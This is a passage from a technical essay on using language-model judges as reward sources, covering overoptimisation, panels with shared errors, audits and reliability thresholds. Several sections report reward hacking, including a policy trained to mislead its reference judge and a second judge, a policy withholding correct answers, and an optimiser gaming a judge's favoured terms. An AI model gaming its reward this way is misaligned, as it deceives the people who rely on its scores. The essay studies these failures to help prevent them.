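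Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Ties probably account for much of that gap, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. If kappa covered the same pairs, the best judge's raw agreement of 0.849 and kappa of 0.511 would imply a chance agreement of 69%.

### The top score is partly luck

Optimisation adds a problem even when errors are random. A response gets the highest score partly because it is good and partly because the judge happened to overrate it. If the score r is true quality q plus an independent error z, and both are normally distributed, then

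E[q | r] = q̄ + (r − r̄) × σ²_q / (σ²_q + σ²_z)

where q̄ and r̄ are averages. The fraction at the end is the generalizability coefficient for responses, as long as judges share no errors.

In the earlier worked example, this coefficient was 0.25. The best-scored of four responses scores about 0.92 points above average, but its expected quality is only 0.23 points above average, and the other 0.69 points are luck. With more candidates, the score and the quality rise in the same proportion.

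Luck of this kind makes a judge's scores too optimistic, but it never makes harder selection harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same formula to make this point. In the paper's experiments, true quality eventually fell, so either the errors broke the formula's assumptions or another effect was also involved. Gao and colleagues think this happened mainly because optimisation led to responses unlike those the judge had learned from.

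### When the policy moves towards a flaw

Their example is answer length, which I illustrate here with invented numbers. Suppose the starting policy writes 100 to 300 words, and each extra hundred words in that range adds one point of quality. A judge that awards a point per hundred words is perfectly reliable and valid in that range. Beyond 300 words, though, each extra hundred lowers quality by half a point. If training pushes the policy to 900 words, the judge's score rises from an average of 2 to 9, while true quality falls from 2 to 0.

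Variance components and validity checks both describe a fixed population of responses. Training changes that population and favours responses the judge overrates. Researchers call it overoptimisation when optimising an imperfect score makes true quality fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect judge, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which were used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model with best-of-n or PPO. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

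They measured drift from the starting policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to responses. With d as its square root, the true gain followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it also fit later results with 60,000. Larger judges and more labels reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the judges were barely better than chance.

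DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimisation in PPO also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

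### Reasoning judges as a source of rewards

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict is usually more accurate, so it might also be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the reference judge to score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others also learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used each judge to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

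Every policy trained with a score-only judge ended up overoptimised. Most reached the training judge's top score of 9, while the reference judge's score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policy's reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell |
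| 8B, reasoning, without the reference judge's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with it | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with it | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, multiplied by 100. They are almost no help in predicting which judges trained policies well, since the policy trained with the highest-agreement judge in the table got worse.

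The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to score well by misleading the reference judge instead of helping the user, as Liu and colleagues found when they read its responses. It also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard's second version. It scored 89.6% there, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, although it started as an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. Policies that started from the two Qwen models didn't do as well on that benchmark. An automatic leaderboard would have ranked the Llama policy near the top without revealing the problem.

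A later experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), found the opposite ordering of judges. It trained policies to write stories using a version of DPO in which the judge keeps comparing new responses. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. On a fixed set of stories, reasoning judges agreed with it more often than answer-only judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet policies trained with answer-only judges were better in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap between the policies' peaks was 126 rating points, enough for the reference judge to prefer the better policy's story about 67% of the time. After their peaks, policies trained with reasoning judges lost 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

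Higher accuracy didn't always produce a better policy among judges of the same kind, either. A reasoning judge saved partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, led to a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

The two experiments differ in task, training method and how the judges learned, so they don't settle whether reasoning helps. But in both, the judges that did best had something in common with the reference judge. Liu and colleagues' best judges had copied the reference judge's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used an answer-only reference judge, which they acknowledge might favour policies trained by answer-only judges. A different, larger judge compared the policies' stories in two of the settings and preferred those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's policy had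 the same opening line.

### Judges age as models change

Responses also change when developers release better models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted models into two groups. The weak models, mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the strong models, mostly newer, solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response from the same model. Judges trained on weak models' responses were always less accurate on strong models' responses, across three base models and three training methods.

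Part of that drop could be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. A fairer comparison tests an old judge and a retrained one on the same strong responses. Retraining on strong responses helped in every setting, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Continuing to train the old judge on new responses worked almost as well for two of the three base models. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training.

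These losses are probably larger during policy training because a policy, unlike new models scored by an old judge, changes in whatever direction raises its judge's score.

An optimiser can exploit a judge without changing any model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running agents that improve themselves, mostly for reviewing contracts. One language model rewrites an agent's instructions, and the version with the best score is kept. Wahi sorts the failures into judge bias, faults in the scoring software, wrong reference labels and reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

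In one case, a judge of written explanations favoured certain terms. The optimiser rewrote the instructions so that the agent used those terms every time, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent better at finding defects. In another case, a contract that lacked required tax clauses was wrongly labelled in the data as compliant. When the agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the instructions. A single wrong label, which would have lowered the score by one point in an ordinary evaluation, made the agent worse at a whole class of contracts.

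Rewriting a judge's scoring criteria four times didn't improve its agreement with the reference scores for code quality. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi's account covers one set of systems, with 9 to 100 cases per test and mostly single runs, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### Why a panel keeps its shared errors

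Averaging several judges helps only with the errors they don't share. If each judge's error has a shared part and a part of its own, the error variance of a panel of k judges is

σ²_shared + σ²_own / k

In the earlier example, one judge's error variance was 0.60, of which 0.15 was shared with the other judges. Using twelve judges reduced the total to 0.19, but adding more cannot bring it below 0.15. The shared part makes up 25% of one judge's error variance but 80% of the panel's, so a policy that exploits the panel's errors will mostly learn the shared ones.

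The same result can be put as a number of independent judges. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, twelve judges are worth 3.2 independent ones, and the limit for any number is 1/ρ = 4.

Two papers have measured this correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of responses from RewardBench.

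| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Open-weight judges (five models, two prompts each) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. A panel of judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

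Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. The three frontier judges agreed with the labels on about 92% of pairs, so a few wrong labels, which good judges would all contradict, could account for much of the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation among the open-weight judges, but those judges made far more mistakes than the frontier judges.

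Judges from different companies can still share errors. Anand found that judges from different families disagree more, but in Hossain and colleagues' data, frontier judges from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did (0.42 against 0.40). A panel that mixed frontier and open-weight judges was the most independent, but its majority vote was less accurate on RewardBench than that of the three frontier judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%), because the open-weight judges were weaker.

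Panels have the same limit when they supply rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained on the average of four models' scores, including its own. Its accuracy on grade-school math improved at first, then fell while the panel's reward kept rising. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a policy that withheld correct answers it was able to give, because its judge had rated answers of that kind as doubtful. Training with a panel had the same effect when several of the judges shared this error.

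A team also can't find shared errors by looking for disagreement between judges. If every judge overrates a response by one point, the differences between their scores stay the same. The theory of panels in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates errors specific to one judge from errors common to all.

### How much the usual remedies help

Developers can collect new labels as the policy changes, limit how far it drifts, and check it with a judge that wasn't used in training, rather than train against one fixed judge until quality collapses.

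Collecting new labels is the best-supported remedy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated that splitting a PPO run into k rounds, with a retrained judge for each, would add βd log k to the final quality. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from four to eight. They didn't test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

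More labels of the same kind help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the limit on KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. They then trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best gain from best-of-n closely followed √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

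The formula also suggests that K, the limit on how far a policy can safely drift, should grow with the logarithm of M. By Aouad and colleagues' upper and lower bounds, ten times as many labels would justify roughly three to ten times as many candidates in best-of-n.

Limiting drift by itself mostly determines when the policy stops drifting. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty worked like ending training early. It could avoid the decline but didn't raise the quality reached at a given distance. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty didn't prevent the decline. Raychev and colleagues got better results with weaker limits. The reference judge's peak ratings rose from about 360 with the strictest limit to about 1,120 with the loosest, so a strict limit can sacrifice far more quality than it preserves.

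Judges kept out of training have a mixed record. Liu and colleagues' reference judge detected the decline of every policy trained with a score-only judge, which the training judges missed completely. But both the reference judge and GPT-4.1 failed with the Llama policy that had learned to mislead the reference judge.

Keeping some test cases out of training is a weaker check. On Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. This suggests that the new instructions weren't fitted to those 81 cases, but the same judge scored both groups, so a flaw in the judge could have raised both pass rates equally.

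## How can one check that a judge is fit to give rewards, and how reliable must it be?

A judge that ranks models well should also give good rewards if four conditions hold:

- The qualities that make one model better than another also make one of the policy's responses better than another.
- True differences between the policy's responses to a prompt are large compared with the judge's errors.
- The judge's errors don't follow features that the policy can change, such as length or tone.
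- The responses in the test resemble those the judge will score during training.

| Condition | How to test it | What a leaderboard shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same qualities matter | Compare judge scores with reference labels on several responses from one policy | Only that the judge notices what separates models on average |
| Differences outweigh errors | Estimate variance components with several judges and reruns | Almost nothing, since averaging over prompts removes most of the error |
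| Errors don't follow features | Check whether the judge overrates long, confident or heavily formatted responses | At most a hint, if the judge overrates models with one style |
| Test resembles training | Take responses from the current policy, and repeat as it changes | Nothing |

A judge that ranks models well may still give poor rewards if the qualities that separate models differ from those that separate one policy's responses. Suppose strong models beat weak ones mostly because of broader knowledge. One policy's responses all draw on the same knowledge, so they may differ mainly in organisation or careless slips. A judge that spots gaps in knowledge but misses slips would rank the models well but reward the responses poorly. Good performance at ranking models is more likely to carry over to rewards in mathematics, where getting the right answer separates both models and responses.

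### An audit on the policy's own responses

A team can test all four conditions with one audit. The sizes here are only illustrative.

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the training set.
2. Have the current policy write eight responses to each, with the same settings as in training.
3. Have the intended judge and three others score every response three times.
4. Collect two independent reference labels for each of the eight responses to 100 of the prompts.
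5. Compute variance components from the judges' scores, and agreement from the labelled responses.
6. Repeat with new responses as the policy changes.

The scoring takes 19,200 calls. Labelling all eight responses to a prompt is better than labelling 800 responses scattered across prompts, because comparing responses within a prompt requires at least two labels for that prompt.

Missing scores can distort the results. In Anand's study, some reasoning models returned empty replies because the token limit left room only for a score. In Zhu's study, 30 of the judge's 210 replies were unusable. The judge's error rate was 4.72% without them, but it would be 18.3% if each counted as an error. An audit should score such replies as training would, for example as zero. The team also has to confirm that reruns are new calls and not stored replies. Anand did this by logging an identifier for each reply.

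Rerunning the judge with the same instructions doesn't show whether its scores depend on their wording, so Zhu proposes scoring the same responses with several paraphrases of the instructions. In simulated studies with 210 responses and three paraphrases, the estimated variance due to wording averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175, but its standard deviation across studies was 0.183. Three paraphrases can therefore reveal a large problem but not measure it well. When the scores are used as rewards, a paraphrase that lowers every score equally makes no difference, so the team should look for paraphrases that change which response scores higher.

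The variance components come from mean squares, as in an ordinary G-study, but after subtracting each prompt's average:

σ²_k = (MS_k − MS_kj) / (n_j n_r)

σ²_kj = (MS_kj − MS_e) / n_r

The subscripts k, j and e stand for responses, judges and reruns. σ²_k is the variance between responses that the judges agree on, σ²_kj is their disagreement about particular responses, and MS_e is the rerun noise. With 200 prompts and eight responses to each, MS_k has 200 × 7 = 1,400 degrees of freedom. Anand's estimate of the variance between models had only 41, and its margin of error was larger than the estimate. Response-level components are therefore easier to measure precisely than model-level ones.

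These components describe a typical judge on the panel. To measure how good the intended judge is, the team needs the labels. It can use them to calculate the within-prompt correlation, pairwise accuracy within prompts, recovery and, for a judge that only passes or fails responses, J. Pairwise accuracy should count a tie as half right, since the system will have to choose between the tied responses at random. The main judge in Landesberg's best-of-four test scored 55.2% this way, compared with 67.6% when ties were left out.

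Labels can also show whether a judge's errors are related to a feature of the response, such as its length. Among pairs of responses with equal labels, a judge with no length bias should score the longer one higher about half the time. If it scores the longer one higher 65% of the time, a policy trained on its scores will probably learn to write longer responses. This check isn't conclusive, because labels are imprecise and the longer response may really be slightly better.

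When the team repeats the audit, it should use the same prompts and rescore some of the old responses. If the scores of old responses have changed, the judge has changed, perhaps because a provider updated the model. If the audit results are worse only for the new responses, the policy now produces responses that the judge scores less accurately. A judge score that rises while the reference score stays flat is the clearest warning. A drop in within-prompt correlation is harder to interpret, because the correlation also falls when the policy's responses become more alike.

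No study discussed so far establishes how often to repeat the audit. A reasonable rule would be to repeat it whenever the judge's average score rises noticeably, since the policy must have changed. Some of the new labels should come from people or correctness tests, because a policy can learn to mislead a second automatic judge too.

### When the reference labels are noisy

Even a perfect judge will disagree with some labels, because people disagree with one another. Suppose a share p of people prefer the more popular response in a pair. The best possible judge picks that response and matches a random person's vote with probability p. Two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If h is their average agreement over all pairs, the highest accuracy that any judge can reach against single votes lies between

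h and ½ (1 + √(2h − 1))

The lower limit applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper limit applies if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

On MT-Bench, human experts agreed with one another on 81% of pairs without ties, so the highest measurable accuracy is between 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% is already in this range. Single votes on those pairs might therefore not show that a newer judge is better.

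Noise lowers correlations too. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, give the standard formula, in which the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of each measure's reliability. A reward audit should correct only for the labels' reliability, because the judge's noise will also be present in training:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the labels)

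The correlation between the two sets of labels estimates the reliability of a single label. It must be computed within prompts, as for the judge. If the labels' reliability is 0.5, a judge with a true correlation of 0.5 will have an observed correlation of only 0.35. Averaging three labels per response raises their reliability to 0.75 and the observed correlation to 0.43.

The correction assumes that the labels' errors are independent of the judge's. If the labels come from a model that shares the judge's bias toward long answers, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

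With one label for each of 800 responses to 100 prompts, the margin of error for a correlation of 0.35 is about ±0.07. For a kind of prompt that makes up only ten of the 100, the margin is about ±0.2. An audit of this size could easily miss a small class of prompts on which the judge prefers worse responses, so prompts where the judge seems likely to fail need extra labels.

### Judges, reruns or responses?

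The components from an audit can go into a D-study for rewards. The invented example below divides the earlier worked example's error variance of 0.60 into three parts:

- The true variance between responses is 0.20.
- Errors that all judges share have a variance of 0.15.
- Each judge's own persistent errors have a variance of 0.30.
- Rerun noise has a variance of 0.15.

The team can afford 16 judging calls per prompt.

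| Responses | Judges | Runs | Correlation with quality | Best-of-n gain, in standard deviations | Training signal | Persistent error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 3.8 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The best-of-n gain is the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the expected quality of the best of n responses, as in the idealised recovery formula. The training signal is (n − 1)ρ², which is proportional to the squared signal-to-noise ratio of an update's estimate of whether some feature of a response makes it better. The last column is the error variance that would remain if the judges could rerun every score without limit.

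Scoring 16 responses once each gives the least accurate scores but the largest best-of-n gain and the strongest training signal. Each extra response adds new information about quality, whereas scoring a response again only makes its score more accurate. Rerunning a judge is the worst use of the budget. Adding judges is the only option in the table that reduces persistent error.

A team might be able to combine these advantages by scoring each group of responses with one judge and changing the judge from group to group. The training signal would stay at 3.8. Over many visits to a prompt, four judges would contribute equally and the persistent error variance would fall to 0.23. The same judge has to score the whole group, or differences in leniency would affect the comparison. These predictions follow from the formulas but would need testing in real training.

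The best design changes if writing responses takes up a large share of the budget. Suppose writing one response uses as much of the budget as three judging calls. The budget for 16 responses with one judge would then also cover eight responses with five judges. Switching to eight responses with five judges would raise the best-of-n gain from 0.88 to 0.96 and reduce the persistent error variance from 0.45 to 0.21, but it would also lower the training signal slightly, from 3.8 to 3.2.

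The calculation also needs labels, because a G-study without them would count the shared error as true variance. It would give a coefficient of 0.35 / 0.80 = 0.44 for a single score, although the score's squared correlation with quality is only 0.25.

### Where 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 come from

People often call a measure reliable if its coefficient is above 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Lance and colleagues traced these cut-offs to a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally, who gave different figures for different purposes:

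| Purpose | Nunnally's advice |
|---|---|
| Early research, to save time and effort | 0.70 |
| Basic research on correlations and group averages | 0.80 |
| Important decisions that depend on one person's exact score | At least 0.90, preferably 0.95 |

Even these figures were matters of judgement. In the 1967 edition, Nunnally accepted 0.50 or 0.60 for early research. Later researchers mostly remembered 0.70 but forgot that it was meant for early research. Lance and colleagues found 40 articles in 11 journals that cited the book for this cut-off, and only four were about early research or developing a new scale.

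Nunnally's high standard for decisions about people comes from the standard error of measurement:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

With a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is 0.32 standard deviations. On an admissions test with a standard deviation of 100 points, a typical error would be 32 points, which could easily change whether a student gets a place. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015), in *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, think even the 0.80 and 0.90 cut-offs are misguided for judging one person's score. They advise looking at the standard error instead, because reliability describes how well scores separate the members of a group.

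A policy benefits when a judge's errors cancel out over thousands of responses, whereas a student rejected because of a test score gains nothing if the test's errors cancel out over other applicants. Each update to the policy is also small, and later updates can correct it. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with perfect scores, training needs about 1/ρ² times as many responses to get the same signal-to-noise ratio as with perfect scores. That is four times as many when ρ² is 0.25 and 1.1 times as many when it is 0.9. A team may prefer to pay for the extra responses rather than for a better judge.

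A judge can therefore give a good reward without a high reliability coefficient if its errors average out. A high coefficient isn't enough either, as the earlier example of a judge that scores only by length shows. The 1994 edition of Nunnally's book warns against ever switching to a less valid measure just because it is more reliable, and this applies to judges too.

Best-of-n is closer to a decision about a person, because the user gets one response and later choices don't correct a bad one. But the alternative is usually a random response from the same policy, so a judge with a modest positive correlation still helps on average.

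### Classical test theory and item response theory for judges

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether these cut-offs can show that a judge is reliable. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use 0.7 as a minimum. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate a hidden quantity, such as a student's ability, from answers to test questions. For a judge, the hidden quantity is the quality θ of a response. The probability that the judge gives response j a score of at least k is

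P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ_j − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes as likely as not, and α measures how sharply the scores respond to quality. Choi and colleagues had seven judges score the same material with four versions of each instruction: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms. Each version had its own α and thresholds, while θ stayed the same. They then computed

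reliability = variance of estimated θ / (variance of estimated θ + average uncertainty about θ)

They also measured how much the relationship between scores and quality changed from one version to another. None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. Replacing a 3-point scale with a 5-point one raised reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95 on three criteria for rating dialogue, but a 7-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

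Zhu objects to treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because reliability also depends on how varied the responses are. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, a classical reliability statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the spread of the responses. The objection seems right, and it matters especially for rewards, since responses from one policy are often similar.

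Zhu suggests computing every reliability figure on the reference labels as well as on the judge's scores. Two more statistics failed this simple check. For verdicts with no errors, the dependability index was 0.54 to 0.68, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85 because it counts the choice of checklist items as a source of error. A team learns more from the judge's mistakes than from these statistics. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so the team would know which items to rewrite.

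Judges in Choi and colleagues' data could also be reliable without agreeing with people. On image tasks, their reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of the same images. The model estimates θ from the judge's own scores, so θ can reflect a consistent bias rather than quality. The model also pools responses to different prompts, which can inflate the reliability estimate.

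Item response theory could still help with rewards by predicting when scores will saturate. Suppose α is 2 and all the policy's responses are equally good. If their quality is exactly at the threshold for the top score, 0.4% of groups of eight responses will contain only top scores. The share rises to 36% if quality is one standard deviation above the threshold, and to 86% at two. A scale that works at the start of training may therefore give no signal later, and we could predict this from the fitted thresholds.

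Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, apply a similar idea to leaderboards. They add a number γ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability of preferring model A to model B becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s_A − s_B)))

where s is a model's strength. A judge with γ near 0 is almost guessing and has little influence on the ranking. In their simulations, treating all judges as equal gave biased rankings, and the confidence intervals missed the true values more often as the data grew. But γ measures how closely a judge follows the fitted ranking, and Xu and colleagues warn against reading it as correctness. A judge that knew only the models' reputations would get a very high γ if the other judges ranked the models in the same order, and it would still be useless for rewards.

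### What each use requires

| Use | Quantity that matters | Support for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking distant models | Generalizability coefficient for models | 0.8 is a convention from research on people |
| Ranking close models | Smallest difference the benchmark can detect | The gap between the models has to exceed it |
| Best-of-n | Recovery on the policy's own responses | Landesberg suggests a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, based mainly on one dataset |
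| DPO pairs | Accuracy on the pairs that the judge selects | None |
| Online training | J or correlation within prompts, reward variance, and errors that follow features | J has to be above 0 in theory, but no higher value has general support |

For close models, the smallest detectable difference is more useful than a coefficient. Anand could estimate it to within about 7%, because the calculation doesn't use the variance between models, which is uncertain.

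Landesberg's figure of 0.4 for best-of-four is a judgement about when the gain becomes worth having, not a point where anything changes abruptly. A team might accept a lower figure if extra responses are cheap to generate, or need a higher one if they are expensive.

For DPO, accuracy on random pairs can understate the quality of the training data. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality orders about 67% of random pairs correctly. If it scores 16 responses and the team keeps only the highest and lowest, the higher-scored one is better about 92% of the time, assuming normal distributions and independent errors. But if the judge favors long answers, those extreme pairs will also differ most in length. The team should therefore label a sample of the pairs it will actually train on. Frick and colleagues' experiment suggests that accuracy matters, but its nine judges are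 too few to show how much is enough.

The evidence for any reliability cut-off is weakest for online training, because the result also depends on the policy, the training method and the length of the run. If a judge passes the audit, the most direct further test is to do a short training run and have people compare the old and new policies without knowing which is which. With about 1,200 votes, a team would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement if the new policy wins 54% of comparisons.
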